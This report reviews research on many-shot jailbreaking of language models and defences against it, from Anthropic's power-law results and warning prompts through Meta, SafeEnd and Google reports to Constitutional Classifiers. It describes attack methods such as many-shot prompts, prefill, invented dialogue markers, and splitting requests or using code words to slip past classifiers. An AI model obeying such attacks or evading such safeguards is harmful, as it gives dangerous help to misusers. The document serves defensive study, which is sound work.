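The researchers then tested whether more of the usual safety training would help by measuring the power law at several points during fine-tuning on example answers and during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised C but left α roughly unchanged. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer to a question asked without examples, but each additional example still weakened its resistance.

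Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a high enough C might be sufficient for a product with a short, fixed context window. But context windows were growing fast. The longest prompts in the tests on harmful requests used about 340 tokens per shot, so the 1,024 shots in the invented example would take about 350,000 tokens, well within a window of a million. An attacker can also lower C again by adding another jailbreak. When the researchers combined many-shot prompts with a text jailbreak based on competing objectives, the combination worked better at every length they tried.

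They next trained a model on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten shots. The prompts covered every combination of harmless and harmful example questions, example answers and final questions, and the target answer to the final question was always harmless. Without the entirely harmless prompts, the model might have learned to treat any series of examples as an attack.

This raised C again but barely changed α, partly because the training improved the model's default answers without stopping it from learning bad behavior from the prompt. After enough training, the model gave harmless answers even without harmless examples, so adding those examples no longer made such answers more likely. Harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely.

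Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers took a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced its usual training prompts about harmful requests with many-shot attacks, again with no more than ten shots. C rose but α stayed the same. Varying the share of attack prompts, up to half of the total, made no important difference.

By this report's standard, the targeted training was a narrow fix. The easiest way to vary a many-shot attack is to add more shots, and the training only raised the number needed for the attack to succeed. An attacker who saw 100 shots fail could still try 400. The researchers did not measure how often the retrained models refused harmless requests.

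The experiments do not rule out that better training could work. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested the fine-tuned model on at most 30, far fewer than the 256 at which the attack was strongest. They expected it to be difficult to change the training without harming the model's other abilities. Other researchers later used fine-tuning to lower the exponent.

The researchers also varied the attack's format by changing how the invented dialogue marked its speakers, as an attacker might do if a company looked for the standard format. The changes affected C but barely changed α, and if anything they made the attack more effective. The researchers suspect that the new formats were less like the model's safety training data, as mismatched generalization would predict. A defence that recognizes one format would therefore also be narrow.

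### Changing the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tested two defenses that add text to the user's prompt without changing the model. One, taken from earlier research, puts examples of good behavior before the attack. The researchers used 20 harmful questions that Claude 2.0 had refused, along with its refusals.

At 205 shots, this defence lowered the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. The small effect is unsurprising if the model learns from the examples, since the harmful ones outnumbered the refusals by about ten to one and were closer to the final question. Adding more refusals might help, but the developer would have to add more whenever attackers lengthened their prompts, and pay to process them, which Anil and colleagues considered impractical. The defence gave only slight protection at every length they tested, too little to make it a good fix even for a narrow purpose.

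The other defence added a warning before the user's prompt that the coming question might be a trick but might also be harmless, and that the model could refuse if answering went against its principles. A one-sentence reminder followed the prompt. At 205 shots, this defence reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, and the rate was also low with fewer shots.

The paper's main text attributes these figures to the deception category, but an appendix describes a test of 256 questions drawn from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the main experiment Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to about 73% of deceptive requests at 205 shots, while the average for the four categories was 59%, much closer to the 61% reported for this test. On 256 questions, the warning cut the number of harmful answers from about 156 to about 5.

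A few sentences did much better than extensive retraining, perhaps partly because the final reminder comes after all the harmful examples. That would fit the tests in *Constitutional adapters*, where safety instructions stopped helping when a lot of filler followed them.

The warning worked against the most obvious variants, prompts with 8 to 205 shots. Its wording is not specific to many-shot prompts, so it might also help against other text jailbreaks, but the researchers did not report testing this. They also did not test it against the altered formats or added jailbreaks that had strengthened the original attack, or let attackers adjust their prompts to overcome it. The protective prompt that Nasr and colleagues defeated had also looked good against known attacks. The 2% result is promising, but it was measured against a fixed attack, and Anthropic's warning still needs testing against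 attackers who try harder to beat it.

Adding the warning takes very little extra computing, because a short paragraph adds almost nothing to a prompt of 70,000 tokens. Its effect on the model's usefulness is unknown, since Anil and colleagues did not test it and recommended that future work do so. The most obvious concern is for people with innocent reasons to send long lists of unpleasant material. For example, a forum's moderators might give the model 200 abusive comments with the action they took on each, and ask what to do with a new one. A warning about tricks could make the model refuse, even though the warning also mentions that the question may be harmless.

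### How Anthropic described its defences

In the blog post, Anil and colleagues say that Anthropic had already put some defences in place. They report more success with methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt" before it reaches the model, and say one of them lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

The figure is the same as the paper's result for the warning text, which modifies the prompt. The paper reports no test of a classifier that examines prompts, and its only classifiers judge the model's answers to count successful attacks. The published evidence comes from adding the same warning to every prompt, though someone who read only the post could easily think that Anthropic had a filter that caught nearly all many-shot prompts.

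Combining the two methods makes sense because a classifier could look for prompts that resemble the attack, and the system could add the warning only to those, so most users would not be affected by it. Anthropic compared its approach to one it used for questions about elections, where it identified relevant prompts and offered additional context. However, the combination would depend on the classifier recognizing new formats, and Anthropic said it was watching for variations that might escape detection.

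Anthropic did not publish the share of attacks that its classifier detected or the share of harmless prompts that it flagged. It also did not specify which defences it had put into which products. In its post, the company acknowledged that it was still studying how the defences affected the usefulness of its new Claude 3 models. The form that accompanies the NeurIPS paper less carefully describes the work as having provided "an effective mitigation". That is fair for the attack as tested on Claude 2.0, but the paper provides no evidence that a company could use the warning without annoying its customers.

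### The attack on later Claude models

Anthropic reported further tests of many-shot jailbreaking in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025. On one test drawn from the 2024 research, Claude Opus 4 gave harmful advice in response to about 25% of many-shot prompts. Anthropic had seen almost exactly the same rate with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and with Claude Opus 3, which was new when Anthropic published the attack.

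This is the best available evidence about what a year of further safety training did. The result can't be compared with the earlier 61%, because Anthropic does not give the number of shots or state whether it used the same questions. But the comparison among the three models suggests that their training had not fixed the problem. There may have been some progress, since more capable models tend to learn faster from examples, and keeping the rate at 25% could have required stronger resistance.

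The same section of the card discusses a related attack, prefill, in which a developer writes the beginning of the model's answer so that it appears to have already agreed. An early version of Claude Opus 4 was seriously vulnerable to this. Anthropic's targeted work lowered the attack's success rate, but it remained slightly above that of previous models. Anthropic could evidently reduce this kind of weakness when it concentrated on it.

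Anthropic called both weaknesses concerning but argued that they did not undermine its protection against the most serious harms, because that protection also relied on safeguards outside the model. The main example is its Constitutional Classifiers. This approach differs from the defenses Anthropic tested in 2024. A separate classifier need not share the model's tendency to follow a long series of examples, and one that checks the model's answer can block dangerous instructions however many shots preceded them. However, the argument covers only the subjects that such safeguards address, and many less serious requests still depend on the model's own refusals.

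Later system cards provide only indirect evidence about many-shot attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, reports that the model's overall cooperation with misuse was less than half that of the best of the company's recent earlier models. This result comes from automated audits, in which another model plays the user and tries many approaches. Such audits measure general resistance more closely than a fixed set of many-shot prompts would, but they can't show whether α fell.

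In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but does slightly worse against prefill attacks. If many-shot attacks exploit similar weaknesses, the general improvement may not have carried over to them either.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no separate section on many-shot jailbreaking. The two products use the same underlying model. Anthropic says Fable 5 is suitable for general release because it has additional safeguards, including classifiers that detect high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

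## Safety training on long prompts at Meta and Google

Anthropic's attempts to train models to resist many-shot jailbreaking made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but did not slow the rise in risk as an attacker added more. In July 2024, less than four months after Anthropic published the attack, Meta reported much better results from training its Llama 3 models.

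### Meta's training for Llama 3

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes adding fine-tuning examples in which the prompt shows an assistant behaving unsafely but the model's own answer is safe. Meta reports that this greatly reduced the share of answers that broke its safety policies and effectively neutralized longer attacks, even those with 256 shots. It also reports "little to no impact" on false refusals and on most measures of helpfulness.

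Meta used two tests of long prompts. One, called Many-shot, follows Anthropic's design, with a final request unrelated to the examples before it. The other, DocQA, supplies a long document and asks questions that might misuse its contents. Meta gives results only for its largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters, and compares it with two unnamed competitors. Llama was safer than either competitor on both tests, but it refused more harmless requests than one of them did.

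Meta's paper omits most of what a reader needs to judge the training, including the number of training examples, the number of shots in them, and the rate of unsafe answers before and after. The number of shots matters most. If Meta trained on 256-shot prompts, its result means that the model learned to handle attacks of a length it was trained on. If Meta trained on ten-shot prompts, as Anthropic did, its result would directly contradict Anthropic's.

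The evidence for the claim about false refusals is also limited. Meta had no set of harmless prompts resembling many-shot attacks, so it did not measure false refusals on that test. The claim must rest on other kinds of prompt, and it is little evidence of whether the models would refuse to help a forum moderator who submits a long list of abusive comments. Because the tests are internal, as Meta acknowledges, outsiders cannot reproduce any of these figures.

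Outsiders can, however, download the models and attack them. Several groups have attacked the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, and found it easy to break with far fewer than 256 shots. Meta may have given this model less of the training, or the training may have worked less well on it. In its general safety work, Meta found that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model, and that smaller models had more trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The outside results don't refute Meta's claim about the 405B model, but they are a good reason not to extend it to the whole family.

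### A flatter curve in a small model

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes a similar method in much more detail. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's 2024 paper. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already safety-trained, on about 4,000 examples.

Some of the examples were attacks, which contained 8 to 49 shots of an assistant answering harmful questions or 8 to 65 shots of an assistant insulting the user. Each attack ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and the model learned only from this last answer. The other examples were ordinary conversations, some of them long, and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning the pattern from the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery included the puzzles to protect in-context learning, the ability that Anthropic feared any fix would damage.

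They combined the training with input cleaning. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a user who can insert these markers can make an invented dialogue look real to the model. A company that hosts a model can strip the markers out, which forces attackers to make up substitutes. Half of the training attacks used the real markers and half used various invented ones.

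Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the model's answers to 100 attacks, and the table shows how many it rated appropriate. The attacks had 48 shots, except those in the third set, which had 28.

| Test set | Meta's model | Meta's model, inputs cleaned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, inputs cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
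| Harmful questions, third source | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Input cleaning alone was enough against harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because such a small model cannot make sense of unfamiliar markers. If so, cleaning would protect a larger model less. Anthropic found that changing the markers did not weaken the attack on Claude 2.0, which supports their explanation. Fine-tuning worked on all four sets with or without cleaning, so it would also help when other people run a downloaded model and do not clean its inputs, though they could remove the protection with further fine-tuning.

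More surprisingly, the power law no longer held on three of the four sets after fine-tuning, and extra shots did not make bad answers more likely. These three included the two sets whose questions came from sources not used in training. On the first set, extra shots still helped the attacker, but about half as much as they had against Meta's model with cleaned inputs.

From this remaining slope, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work again at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens. An attacker could send a prompt that long, because Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, not the 8,192 they give as its context window. The projection is rough, but 256 is also the number of shots at which Meta says its own training still works.

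The measured side effects were small. On 200 harmless requests that sound harmful, the fine-tuned model refused less often than Meta's. It did just as well as Meta's at classifying strings of ones and zeros, a task it could learn only from up to 64 examples in the prompt. That is encouraging for the hospital that wants to sort referral letters, although sorting letters is much more complex. In long everyday conversations, AI judges preferred the answers from Meta's model in 53% of cases and those from the fine-tuned model in about 20%, apparently because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied ordinary data would fix this.

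### Why the result differs from Anthropic's

The simplest explanation for the different results is the length of the training prompts relative to the test prompts. Anthropic tested its fine-tuned model on longer attacks than it had trained on, so its tests measured whether the training generalized to greater lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on no more than 48. Their tests would therefore miss a curve that stayed flat over the trained lengths but fell beyond them.

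They instead attribute the result to including attacks with invented markers in the training data. They report that without these attacks, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. This is plausible, since a model that sees only one format can learn to reject that format instead of the pattern of bad answers. It also fits the flat curves on questions from new sources. Both explanations may be partly right, because varied formats could help the model with new questions while long training prompts help it with long attacks.

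Model size could matter too. Anthropic had found larger models more susceptible to the attack, so an 8-billion-parameter model may be easier to train to resist it.

The choice of measure probably explains little of the difference between the two groups' results. Both tracked the probability of a harmful answer, but Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it over the tokens in the answer, while Anthropic used the answer as a whole. For answers of similar length, this moves the line on the chart up or down without changing its slope. However, a model can do well on the judges' scores in the table at 48 shots while its curve is still falling. Meta's model with cleaned inputs answered 99% of the first set appropriately, yet its slope there was twice as steep as the fine-tuned model's. High scores on short attacks are therefore compatible with Anthropic's findings.

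Two of the methods that Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned also bear on the disagreement. They tried to block the attack by adjusting the model's internal activations. The adjustments either had too little effect or also disrupted ordinary use of the prompt, as one would expect if the attack and in-context learning share a mechanism. In another variant, they also trained the model to predict the bad answers inside the attack, so that it would better recognize which text was its own. This was very effective at flattening the curve, but they judged it too dangerous because the model might be learning the bad behavior.

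Their published result is still the best evidence that Anthropic's finding does not always hold. An experiment that trained a large model on 50 shots and tested it on 500 would show how far the improvement extends. Meta may have run a similar experiment, but its paper does not give the training lengths needed to settle the question.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeEnd, a later defence that needs no training. SafeEnd adds a fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's prompt. The table shows the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that Anthropic's team also used.

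| Model | Released | No defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The effect is large on the two small open models and modest on the two commercial ones, which already resisted about nine attacks in ten. The paper labels these as results for 32 shots, but its text gives Llama's 63.5% as the rate at 64 shots and Qwen's rate as 22% at 32 shots, rising to 39.5%. The undefended figures for the small models therefore seem to be their worst results, which makes the improvement at 32 shots look bigger than it was. The defence held steady in a separate test from 32 to 256 shots, which included two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

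On Llama, the same example was much less effective earlier in the prompt, reducing the success rate only to 58% at the start and to 42.5% in the middle. This helps explain why Anthropic's refusals placed before the attack had done so little, while its warning, which included a reminder after the prompt, had done well. SafeEnd and the warning both worked by placing safety text close to the point where the model begins its answer.

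Chen, Zhang and colleagues theorize that each harmful example acts like a small step of fine-tuning and the refusal acts like a step back. They found some support for the first claim. As they raised the number of shots from 1 to 16, the model's internal representation of the same harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. The second claim is less convincing. Their formula adds the two effects, so it does not explain why position matters so much. Models like Llama also process text from left to right, so an example added after the question cannot change how the model represented the question and can only influence what the model writes next.

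The defence adds only about a twentieth of a second to a 64-shot prompt on Llama. False refusals on two sets of harmless requests rose by less than half a percentage point on Llama. On Qwen they rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on one set and from 1.6% to 3.2% on the other. By comparison, MUSE, a method that trains models to resist harmful conversations, raised Llama's false refusals from 9% to 28% on one set and from 8% to 17% on the other, and many-shot attacks still succeeded against it 25% of the time. Meta claimed that its training had almost no drawbacks, but the MUSE results show that developers can't take this for granted when they train against attacks in context.

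SafeEnd also stopped every attempt at two attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation, which suggests that it works against more than many-shot prompts. But all four attacks in the study came from earlier work, and none was designed to overcome an added refusal. The newest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out more than a year before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, and current models may respond differently to both the attack and the example.

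### What Google has published

Google has more reason than most companies to study long prompts, because it has offered context windows of a million tokens since Gemini 1.5 in 2024. Anthropic's comparison left out Google's models, and Google's own safety reports do not provide the missing results.

The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) breaks down its safety results by language and by type of input, such as text or images, but not by prompt length. It also describes a substantial program of automated red teaming, in which some Gemini models write attacks, others judge the answers, and the scores are used to improve the next attacks. The rate of dangerous-content violations in this test fell from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rate of unhelpful answers fell from 8.9% to 6.1%. This is good evidence of general progress against adaptive attacks. Some of the attacks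 may have been long, but the published figures don't separate them.

The closest thing to a long-prompt test in these results is a privacy test. Google filled prompts with a single repeated character to see whether the model would stop following the pattern and reproduce its training data. The Gemini 2.5 models stopped following the pattern about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data. The test did not measure whether such a prompt would also make the model answer a harmful request.

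Google also reports training Gemini 2.5 against one specific attack, prompt injections hidden in material such as emails. All three automated attack methods that Google tried succeeded less often than they had against Gemini 1.5, but the drops were uneven. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the methods still succeeded 31%, 61% and 64% of the time. These attacks were not jailbreaks, so the rates do not apply to many-shot attacks. They do suggest that Google could have run and published a similar before-and-after comparison for those attacks.

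The more recent model cards follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, lists a context window of up to a million tokens and reports a score of 97% on a test of finding information in long inputs, but that score is an average for lengths up to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the window. Its safety table has rows for text, multiple languages, images, tone and unjustified refusals, but none for long prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from October, devotes a chapter to safeguards against misuse, with sections on how well they resist jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. Google organizes that chapter by subject, so it may cover long attacks without giving them a heading.

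The safety results in the Gemini 2.5 report and the Gemini 3.7 Flash card don't show how often a Gemini model gives harmful help when hundreds of thousands of tokens come before the request. Google may well have tested this privately. Outside tests cover only a small part of the context window. In the SafeEnd study, undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 10.7% of requests after 256 shots. If those shots were as long as the examples in Anthropic's tests, the prompt would be about 90,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the window.

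### Long text with nothing harmful in it

Many-shot training deals with prompts full of bad behavior, but long, harmless text can also make harmful requests more likely to succeed. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that such text raised the success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rate did not rise on Mistral-7B, which refused less often but also became worse at the harmful tasks.

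The increase for Gemini amounts to about five of the 80 requests in the test. Shah and colleagues describe Gemini 2.0 Flash as notably robust, but many-shot attacks in the same study succeeded on it 50% of the time, the highest rate among the four models. Its rate with harmless text was the lowest. On Llama, harmless text succeeded more often than many-shot prompts, which worked 45% of the time. If both attacks exploited a single weakness, the models would probably rank in roughly the same order on each. The results fit better with the earlier suggestion that length weakens refusals in general and harmful examples add a separate effect.

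Training against many-shot prompts would therefore probably not protect a model, or not fully, when a harmful request follows long but harmless text. In Ackerman and Panickssery's training data, prompts full of bad answers always ended in good behavior, and long ordinary conversations always ended in normal help. The easiest rule for a model to learn from this is to be careful when the prompt is full of bad answers. That rule would not help when the surrounding text is harmless, and the ordinary conversations might even make the model less careful. Meta's description of its training also mentions only unsafe examples in the context. Meta found elsewhere that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, so it had to collect data for each one. Similarly, harmless long text may need its own training data.

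Training on many long prompts that end in refusals might instead teach a model to give more weight to the final request, whatever comes before it. Harmless text affected Llama-3.1-8B more than any other model in the study, but this doesn't settle the question, because Meta's training had not made the model resistant to many-shot attacks. A better test would be to surround harmful requests with harmless text and give them to the model that Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned, which did resist many-shot attacks.

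A developer could also train on such prompts directly. It would then have to add just as many long, harmless documents followed by legitimate questions. Otherwise, the model might start refusing the intended users of long context windows, such as a lawyer with a 300-page case file about a poisoning.

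## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Training a chat model to resist long or disguised prompts has side effects that are hard to predict. A classifier outside the model avoids them, and a developer can retrain it within hours when a new attack appears. In January 2025 Anthropic published a detailed design for such classifiers, and a year later it described a replacement that uses less compute.

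In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argue that a person without expertise would need detailed, correct answers to most of a long series of questions, and could not tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question is therefore much less dangerous than one that works on nearly all of them.

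### From written rules to classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons forbids subjects such as acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. It allows others, such as common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. It also lists unrelated crimes, such as counterfeiting money, as harmless, because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content and these examples train it not to flag everything that looks bad.

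Anthropic turns the rules into a classifier in four steps.

1. A language model with no safety training writes questions in every category and then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software varies the examples. It translates them, paraphrases them, changes the system prompt, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes.
3. For some versions, a model also reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new attacks, including very long prompts and attacks spread over several messages.
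4. Anthropic adds harmless material collected from contractors and fine-tunes language models to tell the two sides apart.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and run the process again. Sharma and colleagues found that examples from the harmless list improved detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless content can be stricter about the rest without refusing ordinary questions more often.

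The first system used two classifiers. The input classifier read the whole prompt and also blocked attempts to agree on a secret code with the model. The output classifier read only the answer. Users saw the text as the model wrote it, so this classifier had to work before the answer was complete. After every token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

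A single high estimate is enough to end the answer, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Anthropic built this into the training:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max[s(1), …, s(t)]

- s(t) is the classifier's estimate after t tokens.
- max[…] is the highest estimate up to that point.
- ω is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.
- p(t) is the value that the training compares with the correct label for the whole answer.

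If the estimates for three tokens are 10%, 70% and 20%, the value at the third token is 20% early in training. By the end it is 70%, the highest of the three, which matches a product that can't reverse a decision to stop. Anthropic did not use the maximum from the start because the classifier would then have learned only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

Stopping an answer halfway helps only if the dangerous part has not yet appeared. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of them.

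### Two months of red teaming

Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was protected by a prototype of the system, and about 183 of them actively participated. To earn a reward of up to $15,000, a participant had to find a single jailbreak that drew answers to ten forbidden questions. An automated grader passed an answer if it contained at least half as much of the expected detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

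The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, and Anthropic's central estimate is 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, although nine contained such answers to more than six. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five questions, but the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

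One report seemed to succeed at first because the surrounding software had an error and sent up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, but a real attacker would still have received that text.

This is better evidence than a score on a fixed set of attacks, because the participants knew the architecture, had money at stake, and for most of the program could revise a report after learning which answers had passed. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the methods that succeeded. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grader, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to include many of the expected details.

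However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to use. The experiment showed that a very strict filter could withstand skilled attackers, but left open whether a usable filter could do the same.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that he was disappointed Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of how much partial answers help. They assume that a person completes a step of a weapons project 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best participant, they also assume that a person facing the classifiers gets a full answer to 60% of questions and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then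 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%.

| Steps in the project | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% |

In this model, the classifiers make a 50-step project practically impossible, but they reduce the chance of completing a ten-step project only about eightfold. The model also assumes that a failed step cannot be retried, whereas a real person could ask again. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for harms that depend on a few answers.

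### A version that people could use

Anthropic then built a system that used less compute. It had a longer list of harmless subjects and smaller classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The system covered only chemical weapons and guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The automated test used jailbreaks that worked on a version of Claude without safety training. When only Claude's own refusals stood in the way, 86% of them succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were switched on. Sharma and colleagues report these results for attacks whose techniques they had kept out of the classifiers' training data, including some designed specifically to get past classifiers. The test therefore covers more than variants of known attacks, but all the attacks were fixed in advance and none adapted to the system. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions.

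The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

People who asked harmless questions about chemistry were refused more often than these averages indicate. In a sample of users' harmless chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer questions at the same level of protection, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough at chemistry.

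### The public challenge of February 2025

Human attackers had not yet tested the new system as extensively as the prototype. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak the new system from February 3 to February 10. Participants had to get it to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

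No entrant passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak. It judged another borderline because the entrant had given the model parts of one answer and changed the method substantially for some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The post's results chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count apparently includes only people who had some success. All of them had found the kind of partial jailbreak that worried Willison, and about one in 85 passed all eight levels.

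Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four spent at least 33 hours on the task, and 50 on average. Even those who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. Extending a method to a whole subject therefore took a lot of work, but 50 hours is not much for someone planning a project of several months.

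Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness. The time limit made the challenge harder, because a real attacker would have more than seven days.

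### Use with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first put the classifiers into regular use in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, so it applied stricter protections from its safety policy. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. The public challenge had covered chemical weapons, so its results did not apply directly to the product.

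The deployed classifiers were also smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to give fewer false alarms, which Anthropic acknowledges might make them less robust. In Anthropic's own tests before release, they blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from earlier red teaming, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. That comparison favors the newer system, because the attacks were already known and Anthropic usually uses such data to improve its classifiers.

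Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower defences. It used more powerful classifiers to check stored conversations, offered rewards of up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and paid other companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. Organizations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the classifiers, which spares them some false refusals in their daily work but requires them to go through vetting.

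Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness. It divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, had a language model write many variations on the earlier ones, and retrained the classifier on those variations. This reduced the success rate of the later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but it also raised the rate of false alarms on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Creating the new classifier took less than an hour, although putting one into service could take days.

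Anthropic expected that the system could be broken, but predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. It also said that any such jailbreak would probably make the model's answers worse, but its own researchers later challenged this assumption.

### Harm visible only in the whole exchange

Further red teaming revealed a weakness in having one classifier check only the prompt and another check only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks that split a request into scattered pieces so that the prompt looked harmless, and others that disguised the answer. The output classifier could miss harmful instructions written in code words because it had no access to the prompt in which the user had defined them.

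Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then reads the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always together with the prompt. It needed no special training because Anthropic's existing input classifier already did this well when given the whole conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting what they call high-risk vulnerabilities, jailbreaks that get the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one, less than half the rate. Four of the 13 jailbreaks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, as did one of the two on the new design, after 100 hours.

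The improvement is plausible because the new classifier has information that the old ones lacked, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four such jailbreaks on average, with about a one in five chance of two or fewer. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run because a larger model had to read the answers.

### A cheap check before the expensive one

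To reduce compute, Anthropic arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small model checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger model, which decides whether to block them. The small model can raise many false alarms because its flags alone don't cause refusals. In the first version of the cascade, it passed on about 10% of traffic, and the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and better software had already reduced the larger classifier's compute by a factor of three, so the cascade reduced the total by a further factor of slightly less than two.

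The final version replaces the small model with a probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results into one score, and a positive score points to harm. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

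Simple probes made too many mistakes, and Anthropic changed the training in two ways. It averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not set off an alarm. It also changed how much each point in a conversation counts in training:

w(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z/τ)

- z(t) is the averaged score at token t.
- τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Anthropic used 1.
- Σ adds up the same expression for every token position in the conversation.
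- w(t) is the share of the training penalty that comes from token t.

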